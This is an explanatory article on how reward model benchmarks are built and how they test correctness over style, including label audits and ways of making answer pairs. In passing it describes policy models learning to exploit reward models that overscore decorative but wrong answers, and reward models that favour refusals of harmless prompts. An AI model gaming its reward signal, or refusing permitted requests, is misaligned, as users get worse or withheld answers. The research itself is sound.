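# How reward model benchmarks test for correctness rather than style

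## Reward models, preference pairs and the first RewardBench

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers use these numbers to train other language models and to choose among several answers to the same prompt. Since the numbers stand in for human judgement, a systematic error in them passes into the models trained on them. Reward model benchmarks test for such errors directly. Each one contains prompts with answers of known relative quality and measures how often the reward model scores the better answer higher.

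Better answers tend to look different from worse ones. They may be longer, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone, so a reward model that has learned to recognise only these features can pass a test without detecting any mistakes. Much of the work in designing a good benchmark goes into preventing this.

### Learning from preference pairs

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. People read a prompt and two answers, and the one they prefer is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Language models or automatic checks can also supply the labels. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard way to build a reward model, in which developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number.

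To fit that number to the labels, they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected answer and $r(x,y)$ the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_c)}$ gives the second form, which shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to every score would change no probability, so a reward of 4.48 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

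Training then adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. A pair with equal scores contributes $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points the contribution falls to 0.13, and if it trails by two points it rises to 2.13.

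This loss doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If labellers usually picked the longer answer, a model can lower its loss by rewarding length, whether the longer answers were more complete or only seemed so. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Singhal and colleagues that found a strong correlation between the length of an output and its reward. Length is the best-known surface cue, a feature that can indicate which answer is labelled "chosen" without showing which answer is correct. Formatting and tone are also surface cues.

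Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model, but the trained model can still be used to score answers. An answer's score, called an implicit reward, depends on the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, from which training started. The larger the ratio, the higher the reward. When Lambert and colleagues left the reference model out of this calculation for fourteen DPO models, average accuracy dropped by between 4.5 and 18 points.

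### Judges

A judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to state in text which answer is better, or to rate a single answer. Lambert reproduces a widely copied prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation. Developers use it to instruct the judge to compare two assistants' answers for helpfulness, accuracy, depth and other qualities, write a short explanation, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. The instructions also include ignoring the answers' order and length.

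Those last instructions address real biases but do not fully solve the problem. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists length and position among the common biases that researchers have documented in judges. Position bias can arise because a judge comparing two answers reads both at once, whereas a standard reward model scores each answer separately. Judges also cost more to run, especially if they write out their reasoning, but they need no special output layer, and a developer can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt.

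### What the scores are for

Best-of-n selection is the simpler of the two main uses. A language model writes *n* answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) drew 16 answers to each prompt and treated the top-scoring one as the model's response. The reward model has to tell apart answers from a single source, which will often be very similar in style.

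The other use of a reward model is to train a language model, which researchers call the policy model. The policy model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), generally with a penalty that keeps the policy model from changing too much. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the full procedure for summaries of Reddit posts, which is to collect human comparisons, fit a reward model to them, optimise the policy model with PPO, and repeat the cycle if needed. Mistakes in the reward model matter more here than in best-of-n selection, because the policy model can learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

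### Pairwise accuracy and the cat

The basic benchmark score is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_c,y_r)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big]$$

In this formula, $D$ is the set of test pairs, $|D|$ is the number of pairs, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Random guessing scores about 50%. A win by a hundredth of a point counts as much as a win by five points, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

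*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that shows how much this can hide. It used a public reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, to score three short answers about Schrödinger's cat. The first answer, which correctly says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, received 4.48. The second is identical except that it wrongly says "entanglement" instead of "superposition", and it received 4.47. The third, which repeats the error and adds a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, received 4.66.

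A benchmark that paired the first answer with the second would record a win, though the 0.01 margin is hardly evidence of understanding. Pairing the first with the third would record a loss, and best-of-n selection over all three would return the third. In training, a policy model that started from the second answer would gain 0.01 by correcting the physics and 0.19 by keeping the mistake and adding the decorative clause. This is one hand-picked example from one model, so it cannot show how often such reversals happen, but it shows why the choice of wrong answer determines what a pair measures.

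### How RewardBench was built

Before 2024, developers mostly checked reward models against held-out portions of older preference datasets. Lambert and colleagues considered these poor tests because human labellers disagree so often that accuracy reaches at most roughly 60 to 70%. Several newer training datasets had no test portion. Their alternative, RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in March 2024, paired each prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer. The reason for the preference was meant to be something a person could verify, such as a bug or a false statement.

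The core of RewardBench has 2,985 of these trios in four sections. Most come from existing evaluations, which the team filtered or rearranged.

| Section | Source and number of pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (358) | AlpacaEval Easy, 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B |
| | AlpacaEval Length, 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B |
| | AlpacaEval Hard, 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Davinci003 |
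| | MT-Bench Easy, 28, and Medium, 40 | GPT-4 rating of 10 (Easy) or 9 (Medium) | GPT-4 rating of 1 (Easy) or 2 to 5 (Medium) |
| Chat-Hard (456) | MT-Bench Hard, 37 | GPT-4 rating of 7 to 8 | GPT-4 rating of 5 to 6 |
| | LLMBar Natural, 100 | Better answer, checked by hand | Worse answer |
| | LLMBar Adversarial, 319 | Follows the instruction | Off-target or unhelpful answer |
| Safety (740) | Ai2 refusals data, 200 | Refusal from GPT-3.5 | Dangerous or offensive answer |
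| | XSTest Should Refuse, 154 | Refusal | Compliance |
| | XSTest Should Respond, 250 | Compliance | Refusal |
| | Do-Not-Answer, 136 | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
| Reasoning (1,431) | PRM Math, 447 | Human reference solution | Wrong solution from a GPT-4 variant |
| | HumanEvalPack, 984 | Working code | Buggy code |

In most pairs in RewardBench's Chat section, the chosen answer comes from a much stronger model than the rejected one. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo won 97.7% of comparisons against a baseline, while Alpaca 7B won 26.5%. A reward model could pick the chosen answer in such pairs by recognising the stronger model's style. The Length subset removes one such cue, length, by pairing two models whose answers average 1,790 and 1,774 characters.

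The harder chat pairs come from LLMBar, a collection built to fool judges. In its largest adversarial subset, which has 134 pairs, the rejected answer responds to a similar but different instruction. In another 92 pairs, it responds to an instruction that GPT-4 wrote to resemble the original. In 47 more, it is a deliberately unhelpful answer generated by GPT-4, and people wrote the remaining 46 pairs by hand. The rejected answers can read well even though they fail to do what the user asked.

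Reasoning accounts for nearly half the trios and comes closest to testing only correctness. The code pairs cover the same 164 problems in six programming languages, and the two versions often differ by only one or two tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The mathematics pairs test correctness less reliably because people wrote the chosen solutions and a model wrote the rejected ones, so a reward model could identify the chosen solution just by recognizing human writing. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the formats in the reasoning section may contain spurious correlations of this kind.

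Team members also read the pairs, except those that a source dataset's creators had already filtered. Their instructions were to put consistency ahead of quantity, not to skip a pair because it was hard, and not to allow a refusal as the chosen answer outside Safety. They threw out about 10% of the MT-Bench completions, and they removed an AlpacaEval pair on chocolate chip cookies because both recipes contained errors.

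Even so, the checking was uneven. In one MT-Bench pair that the team kept, the task is to count how often "Amazon" and two other words occur in a paragraph. "Amazon" occurs seven times. The chosen answer gives two and the rejected answer gives one, so both are wrong, though the chosen answer is closer. The team reports that the pairs in MT-Bench Hard differ mostly in style, such as a short answer against a long one, and that reviewers kept the existing preference if there was some reason for it. These subsets are small, but they show that the "chosen" answer in RewardBench is not always correct.

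### Scoring and first results

Within Chat, Chat-Hard and Safety, every prompt counts equally. In Reasoning, the team raised the weight of the mathematics pairs so that mathematics and code each make up half of the section score, which means that one mathematics pair counts for about 2.2 code pairs. A fifth section, Prior Sets, averages accuracy over four older preference test sets with some 17,000 pairs between them, giving each set equal weight whatever its size. The overall score is a weighted average of the section scores, with Prior Sets at half weight because of its noise and loosely defined tasks:

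$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat-Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

Sections count equally regardless of size, so each of the 358 pairs in Chat, the easiest section, moves the total score about four times as much as an average Reasoning pair.

In Ai2's *RewardBench* launch post, which covered more than 30 models, Starling-RM-34B ranked first and DPO models took three of the next four places. By the June 2024 version of the paper, the team had tested more than 80 models, and Starling-RM-34B had fallen to fifth among open models, behind the much smaller ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. The results below are percentages from that version.

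| Model | Type | Score | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judge | 88.1 | 92.3 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 92.0 | – |
| GPT-4 (0125 preview) | Judge | 84.3 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 70.9 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Reward model | 81.4 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
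| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | DPO model | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |

Gemini's total leaves out Prior Sets, and every model in the table with a Prior Sets score did worse there than overall. On the four core sections alone, ArmoRM averages 90.8, so its lead over the best judge was wider than the published totals suggest. But a year later a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, narrowly topped the results that Malik and colleagues published for RewardBench 2.

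Scores on Chat were close to the ceiling from the start and did little to separate these models. Chat-Hard separated them sharply, and its subsets reveal more than its average. Starling-RM-34B ranked 91% of the LLMBar Natural pairs correctly, but only 31% of the pairs with a neighbouring instruction. A model that could not tell the two answers apart would score near 50%, so something in the wrong answers was raising their scores, much as the extra clause did in the answer about the cat.

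The Safety section is designed to guard against the shortcut of always favouring caution. The cautious answer is right in 490 pairs and wrong in the other 250, so a reward model that took this shortcut would score 66% for the section, and the bias would be visible in its subset scores. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a DPO model, came close to this pattern. It preferred the refusal for 93% of dangerous prompts but the helpful answer for only 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming. UltraRM-13B showed the opposite tendency, preferring the refusal for 18% of the dangerous prompts and the helpful answer for 95% of the harmless ones.

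## Choosing prompts and establishing which answer is better

Most of RewardBench's prompts came from older evaluations, and the teams that built later benchmarks had to decide whether to reuse such prompts or find new ones. Old test questions usually come with an answer key or unit tests that show whether an answer is correct. Designers who use questions people typed into a chatbot have no key or tests, so they have to establish which answer is better themselves.

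### Old test questions and new user prompts

RM-Bench takes all its prompts from existing datasets. Liu and colleagues took the chat prompts from AlpacaEval, the coding prompts from HumanEvalPack and the mathematics prompts from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The safety prompts come from three datasets that RewardBench also used. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,327 prompts, 529 of them in mathematics.

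*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) converts harder tests into pairs for examining judges. Its 154 knowledge pairs come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions with up to ten options each. The 98 reasoning pairs and 56 mathematics pairs come from LiveBench, and the 42 coding pairs come from LiveCodeBench, which collects programming contest problems. LiveBench's maintainers add questions every month, so a model is less likely to have already seen them.

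Malik and colleagues instead took about 70% of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts from unreleased queries in WildChat, a project that records people's conversations with chatbots. These prompts make up four of the six domains: Factuality, Precise Instruction Following, Math, and Focus, which tests whether an answer stays on topic. The safety prompts come from CoCoNot, an existing collection about when a model should decline a request, and the team wrote the prompts for the sixth domain, Ties, with some help from AI models. They used classifiers to rate quality and identify topics, inspected the results, and cut about 3,000 initial prompts to the final 1,865. They also compared the prompts with twenty widely used evaluations to make sure none overlapped.

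To show that a benchmark predicts the results of using a reward model, researchers usually report a correlation across many reward models between benchmark accuracy and those results, such as the score on MATH under best-of-n selection. If the benchmark's own pairs also come from MATH, both measurements depend on familiarity with that dataset as well as on the ability to judge mathematics. A reward model whose training data included MATH solutions will do better on both.

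Suppose that a reward model's score on any test made from MATH is the sum of three independent parts with equal variance: general skill at judging mathematics, familiarity with MATH, and chance. A benchmark and a downstream test both made from MATH share the first two parts, so their correlation is 2/3, or about 0.67. On new problems, familiarity doesn't help, so the downstream score consists only of skill and chance, and its correlation with the same benchmark falls to $1/(\sqrt{3}\times\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.41. A developer who took 0.67 as a general forecast would greatly overestimate how well the benchmark predicts performance on new problems.

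Malik and colleagues make this argument for new prompts, and their best-of-n experiment shows how easily overlap can arise. Three of its seven downstream tests, MATH, AlpacaEval 2 and HumanEval+, closely match RM-Bench's sources for mathematics, chat and code.

### Human votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with one dataset of human votes and another of answers with verifiable correctness. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The team sampled 50,000 of these comparisons so that each of 20 models appeared equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, then drew 16,038 pairs from the rest. The votes came from 6,120 people writing in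 more than 121 languages, although 55% of the prompts are in English.

One argument for using votes is that a reward model is meant to stand in for people. According to *CHARM* (2025), an ideal reward model should give scores that correlate strongly with Chatbot Arena ratings. On this view, a clear layout or a suitable tone is part of an answer's quality, since a correct answer that the user can't follow is of little use. Votes also reflect the prompts that people send, and a team can collect new ones whenever models or tastes change. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, accuracy on the votes correlated more strongly with users' ratings of the trained language models than accuracy on the correctness data did. But those ratings were also based on Chatbot Arena votes, so the comparison favoured votes for much the same reason that a downstream test on MATH favours a benchmark made from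 MATH.

Individual votes are noisy, so one person's vote is weak evidence of which of two answers is correct. The best entry on PPE's human data, an ensemble of judges, agreed with only 68.6% of the votes. We can't tell how close that is to the best possible score without knowing how often two users would agree about the same pair. The same ensemble ranked the 20 models almost exactly as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.97, because much of the noise cancels out over thousands of comparisons.

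### Correctness before style

Tan and colleagues think votes become less reliable as questions become harder. Most people can tell whether a sentence uses gender-neutral language, but few can check the capacity of a noisy communication channel, which is the subject of one JudgeBench question. Voters who can't check the answers may choose the one that is longer or sounds more plausible.

One proposal is that a judge should compare answers on three criteria in a fixed order: whether they follow the instructions, whether they are factually and logically correct, and, only if both answers pass those tests, style. In the proposal's example, the question is "What is the capital of Spain?" "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt the question. "Madrid" would beat both, even if it were plainly written.

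The order is strict, so polish cannot make up for a wrong answer. This helps benchmark designers because, if two answers both address the question and only one is correct, the label doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The weakness is that correctness is often a matter of degree. A full recipe that misnames one ingredient may be more useful to a cook than an accurate sentence about the dish, and the order sets no threshold for how small an error must be before it no longer determines which answer is better. Still, the order is a better basis for a benchmark meant to test correctness than votes, which mix correctness and style in unknown proportions.

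### Answer keys and unit tests

PPE's correctness data contains 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each. The prompts come from MMLU-Pro, MATH, the graduate-level science test GPQA, the programming test MBPP-Plus, and IFEval, which contains instructions that a program can check. One of four language models wrote all the answers to each prompt, and the original test's checker marked them. Frick and colleagues assume that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, which is close to what JudgeBench's order requires.

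A checker of this kind usually tests only the final answer, so a model that picks the right letter after nonsensical reasoning still gets full marks. This is one reason PPE excludes most prompts on which fewer than 10% of the answers were correct. It also excludes those with more than 90% correct as too easy.

Checkers can also mark correct answers as wrong. JudgeBench's multiple-choice prompts tell the model to finish by writing its chosen letter five times, and a program searches for that string. Tan and colleagues found that the program had rejected some correct solutions over small formatting differences. If such a solution were paired with one the program accepted, both answers would be right, and a judge could pick the "better" one by format alone. The team therefore had GPT-4o-mini mark every answer again for correctness alone and removed those on which it disagreed with the program.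 When they read the disagreements, they found that formatting was the cause.

Liu and colleagues used unit tests for RM-Bench's code and answer keys for its mathematics, but open-ended chat has neither. They removed 286 AlpacaEval prompts that did not depend on factual knowledge, which left 519. GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, and the team inserted errors into them to create the rejected ones. Human annotators then checked that each chosen answer was factually correct and each rejected one contained an error, rather than voting on which they preferred. The team dropped any prompt that failed either check, leaving 129 of the 519.

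### Labels from other models

New user prompts need another source of correct answers. For the Math domain of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues sampled five answers from each of eight models and took the most common result as a provisional answer key. A small language model then compared every answer with that key. The key will be wrong if most of the models share a misconception. The comparison was also unreliable, because users' questions allow different units, different rounding and long written answers, so the team checked all 183 items by hand.

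Two AI judges labelled the Factuality items. GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate, and the team combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones for each item. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. The team discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. This check can catch errors that only one model makes, but not errors that both share. It probably also removed some items that were correctly labelled but hard.

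The benchmark's published results suggest that these labels depend a good deal on how the models are prompted. Both labelling models had agreed with every Factuality label that was kept. But when the team tested them as judges on the finished items, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.3% and GPT-4o only 56.8%. For labelling, the team had asked the models about accuracy, but in the test it asked them which answer was best overall or had them rate answers from 1 to 10. Tied ratings also earned only partial credit, so the models' inconsistency explains only part of the gap between their earlier agreement and these scores.

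AI labels can also favour models that resemble the labeller. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the GPT-4 labels on some Chat-Hard pairs bias RewardBench towards reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks, takes more precautions. A panel of three AI judges scores each attempt from 1 to 5, and the median becomes its score. No judge scores attempts from a model on the panel. Another judge then compares the two attempts directly, and the benchmark keeps the pair only if this verdict agrees with the scores. Two people also audited a sample.

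Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o apply written rules to decide whether an answer in the Safety domain should refuse or comply, and they checked about half the items themselves. They left out four of CoCoNot's categories because developers still disagree about the right behaviour, so no label would be fair. These were subjective questions, underspecified requests, requests that treat the model as a person, and requests that need a medium the model can't handle, such as images or sound.

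### Auditing the finished labels

These checks missed a fair number of errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on almost 21,000 items from RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and three multiple-choice tests. They used a method from educational testing. Stronger models should agree with a correct label more often than weaker ones, so a label is suspect if agreement falls as ability rises.

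The probability that model $m$ agrees with the label of item $i$ is

$$P(y_{im}=1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's overall ability, $b_i$ the item's difficulty and $a_i$ how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The weakest models agree with the label at rate $c_i$ and the strongest at rate $d_i$. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with $d_i = 1$, so that agreement climbs towards certainty, and once with $d_i = 0$, so that it sinks towards zero. They flagged the item if the second curve fitted better.

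This flagged 874 items, or 5% of those analysed. The analysis left out items on which every general-purpose model gave the same answer. The shares below for whole benchmarks are calculated from the counts Land and Bikel give for each part.

| Benchmark | Flagged items | Share | Part with the highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86 of 2,126 | 4.0% | Chat, 13% |
| RewardBench 2 | 139 of 1,373 | 10.1% | Precise Instruction Following, 21% |
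| RM-Bench | 596 of 9,102 | 6.5% | Chat, Hard pairs, 32% |
| JudgeBench | 21 of 241 | 8.7% | Knowledge, 14% |

To test the flags, they gave GPT-5.4 each item together with other models' arguments for and against the label. It judged 81% of the flagged items to be wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. These figures imply that 6 to 7% of all the items analysed have a wrong or debatable label.

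Some errors are older than the benchmark. One JudgeBench question describes a hawk that drops its prey from 180 metres, with the prey following the curve $y = 180 - x^2/45$, and asks how far the prey travels. It lands at $x = 90$, so the length of its path is

$$L = \int_0^{90}\sqrt{1+\frac{4x^2}{2025}}\;dx \approx 209.1 \text{ metres}$$

One calculus problem in JudgeBench has a wrong answer key. The original problem had the correct solution, but an error entered the key when MMLU-Pro's developers turned the problem into a multiple-choice question with ten options, and JudgeBench reused that key. The chosen answer gives 198.7 and the rejected one 202.7. A judge that works out the integral will find that both are wrong and that the rejected answer is slightly closer.

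Unit tests can also miss errors, as in a RewardBench coding problem that asks for an average rounded to the nearest integer. The chosen program always rounds down, so it gives 3 for the average of 2 and 5, while the rejected program correctly gives 4. In a JudgeBench mathematics pair that was kept after the second marking, both answers reach the correct total of 14, but neither follows the instruction to write a letter five times. The chosen answer leaves the letter out, and the rejected one writes it eight times. GPT-4's labels can also be wrong. In a RewardBench pair about business etiquette in Japan, it gave the higher rating to a long list that claims women are expected to lead meetings.

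RM-Bench's Hard chat pairs match a short chosen answer with a longer rejected one that contains an error, and the short answer is sometimes too short to be useful. In a pair about how to make escargot, the chosen answer summarises the recipe in a sentence, while the rejected answer lists ingredients, quantities and an oven temperature. Every general-purpose model in the audit preferred the rejected answer. Land and Bikel told the models to consider helpfulness and level of detail as well as accuracy, so many of these flags reflect a disagreement over what "better" means. JudgeBench's order of criteria would not clearly support the label either, since a one-sentence summary hardly follows an instruction to explain how to cook something.

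The audit has limits. GPT-5.4 was one of the 114 models, and removing it hardly changed the ranking of suspect items, but strong models may share the same mistakes. A difficult question with a tempting wrong option can also look like a labelling error, because weak models guess while strong ones all choose it. That may be why the method flagged six questions from GPQA, whose answers experts had checked. Land and Bikel recommend treating the flags as a list for people to review.

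Another audit shows how much the number of confirmed errors can depend on the reviewer. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 suspicious pairs among the 8,552 in the test portion of HH-RLHF, an older dataset of human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. The number fell to 118 when at least two of three models had to agree, and to 38 when all three had to. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

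Making a benchmark harder can also raise its error rate. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents this for image recognition, where keeping only the pictures that models get wrong concentrates the wrong labels. Suppose 2% of a test's labels are wrong, and a strong model fails 90% of those items but only 20% of the others. Among the items it fails, the share of wrong labels is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.9}{0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.2} \approx 8.4\%$$

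A designer who keeps only those items has quadrupled the error rate without changing a single label.

### How wrong labels limit the score

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of a benchmark's pairs have the worse answer labelled as chosen, and that a reward model picks the truly better answer with probability $p$ whether or not the label is right. The model earns a point on a mislabelled pair only by making a mistake, so its expected accuracy is

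$$A = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With 5% of labels wrong, this becomes $A = 0.9p + 0.05$. A perfect reward model scores 95%, so it appears to make 50 mistakes on 1,000 pairs, and a model that really makes 20 appears to make 68. Measured differences between models also shrink by a tenth, so true accuracies of 98% and 94% are measured as 93.2% and 89.6%. A perfect model also scores 95% on best-of-4 items, which have one chosen and three rejected answers, if 5% of them have the wrong answer labeled as best.

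Subjective pairs lower a benchmark's ceiling half as much as wrong labels do. If two answers are equally good, even a perfect model can match the label only by chance, so each percentage point of such pairs lowers the ceiling by half a point. A benchmark with 5% wrong labels and another 5% subjective pairs has a ceiling of 92.5%.

If four-fifths of the flagged items in RewardBench 2 have wrong labels, a perfect reward model would score about 92% on the parts the audit covered. The best model in Malik and colleagues' original results averaged 77.2%, so bad labels explain only a small part of why those scores were low, though they matter more as scores approach that limit.

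All this assumes that a reward model's mistakes are independent of the labellers' mistakes. If the labellers tended to prefer long answers and a reward model does too, it will agree with many of the wrong labels. If 5% of labels are wrong, a model that is right on 97% of the correctly labelled pairs and agrees with every wrong label scores $0.95\times0.97+0.05$, or 97.2%, while a perfect model scores 95%. A score above the ceiling is therefore a reason to suspect that a reward model has the labellers' biases or has seen the benchmark's labels in training.

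## Drawing a right and a wrong answer from the same model

Even a correctly labeled pair is a poor test if a reward model can identify the wrong answer without noticing the mistake. The easiest way to build pairs has this problem. A designer takes one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, and labels the strong model's answer "chosen", as Lambert and colleagues did for RewardBench's AlpacaEval pairs.

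### The trouble with strong-versus-weak pairs

When the right answer comes from a stronger model than the wrong one, a reward model can choose by the stronger model's style. The two answers also usually differ in many ways at once, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, the pair can't show whether a reward model is sensitive to a small error. Tan and colleagues add that judges often favour answers they wrote themselves, so a judge's score can depend on which model's answers the designer used.

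A simple model shows how much damage a style cue can do. Suppose a reward model detects the mistake in a share $d$ of the pairs. In the rest it goes by style, which points to the chosen answer with probability $s$. Its accuracy is

$$A = d + (1-d)\,s$$

If $s$ is 0.95, a reward model that detects 30% of the mistakes scores 96.5%, and one that detects 60% scores 98%. If style doesn't help, $s$ is 0.5 and the same two models score 65% and 80%. The style cue raises both scores and shrinks the gap from 15 points to 1.5.

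Labelling answers by which model wrote them also produces wrong labels, because a strong model sometimes gives the worse answer. Land and Bikel found that bad labels most often came from building the dataset with a rule that marks an answer as correct whether or not it is better. RewardBench's Chat section, where suspect labels were most common, relies heavily on one such rule, which marks the stronger model's answer as correct.

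### How JudgeBench makes its pairs

Tan and colleagues start from the idea that a model that can't answer a question correctly every time will also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Take a hard question that has an answer key or tests.
2. Have one strong model, GPT-4o, answer it *k* times.
3. Grade every answer.
4. Discard the question if all the answers are right or all are wrong.
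5. Pair one right answer with one wrong answer.

For the knowledge category, the team drew 100 questions from each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects and collected five GPT-4o answers to each question, 7,000 in total. GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to 347 of the 1,400 questions. The team then randomly picked 11 pairs per subject, for 154 of the benchmark's 350 pairs.

If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and its attempts are independent, the question survives the fourth step with probability

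$$P(\text{keep}) = 1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

With five attempts, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is 94% for a question the model gets right half the time, 41% for one it gets right 90% of the time, and 5% for one it gets right 99% of the time. The procedure therefore tends to select questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently.

The filter also lets in some lucky guesses. A model that guesses blindly among ten options has $p = 0.1$, and 41% of the questions it guesses on pass the filter. Five attempts are too few to distinguish luck from knowledge, and PPE's 32 make this easier.

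JudgeBench's question about a noisy channel shows how close the two answers can be. The channel's output is a signal plus independent noise of power 1, and the output's average power may not exceed 2. The question asks for the capacity in bits, which is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\text{signal power}}{\text{noise power}}\right)$$

The output's power is limited to 2 and is the sum of the signal's power and the noise's power of 1, so the signal has a power of 1 and the capacity is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 = 0.5$. GPT-4o reached this result in one answer. In the other, it treated 2 as the signal's power and got $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 3 \approx 0.7925$. Both answers state a capacity formula, substitute numbers and finish with a definite result. To choose correctly, a judge has to notice that the limit applies to the output.

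GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair, so the two sets also look alike overall. The right answers average 562.29 tokens and the wrong ones 561.16, although the two answers in a pair may still differ in length.

### The same method in RM-Bench

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench's mathematics and code pairs in nearly the same way. They sampled several answers per prompt from GPT-4o at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves plenty of randomness, and kept one right and one wrong answer. They dropped any prompt that did not produce both. This left 228 of the 984 code prompts (23%), close to the 25% of MMLU-Pro questions on which GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers.

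In one code prompt, the task is to write a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so 14.5 must become 15. The chosen program treats halves as a special case. The rejected program calls Python's built-in `round`, which rounds halves to the nearest even number and so turns 14.5 into 14. The longer versions of the rejected answer also include the false claim that `round` behaves as the task requires. The code doesn't look careless, and a programmer could easily make the same mistake.

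Reward models did badly on such pairs. The top 20 in Liu and colleagues' results had average accuracies of 51% to 71% in mathematics and 50% to 59% in code. These averages include comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, so they reflect both the difficulty of spotting subtle errors and style bias.

### Early JudgeBench results

The scores below, in percent, come from the paper that Tan and colleagues published in 2025, and the models in it are now old.

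| Model | Type | Overall | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | Judge | 80.9 | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| o1-preview | Judge | 75.4 | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Judge | 73.1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge | 64.3 | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 64.3 | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 |
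| GPT-4o | Judge | 56.6 | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Judge | 40.9 | 38.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 33.3 |

The top three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When o3-mini's reasoning setting was raised from low to high, its score rose by 20 points on reasoning pairs but by less than 5 on knowledge pairs, where a judge may lack the fact it needs.

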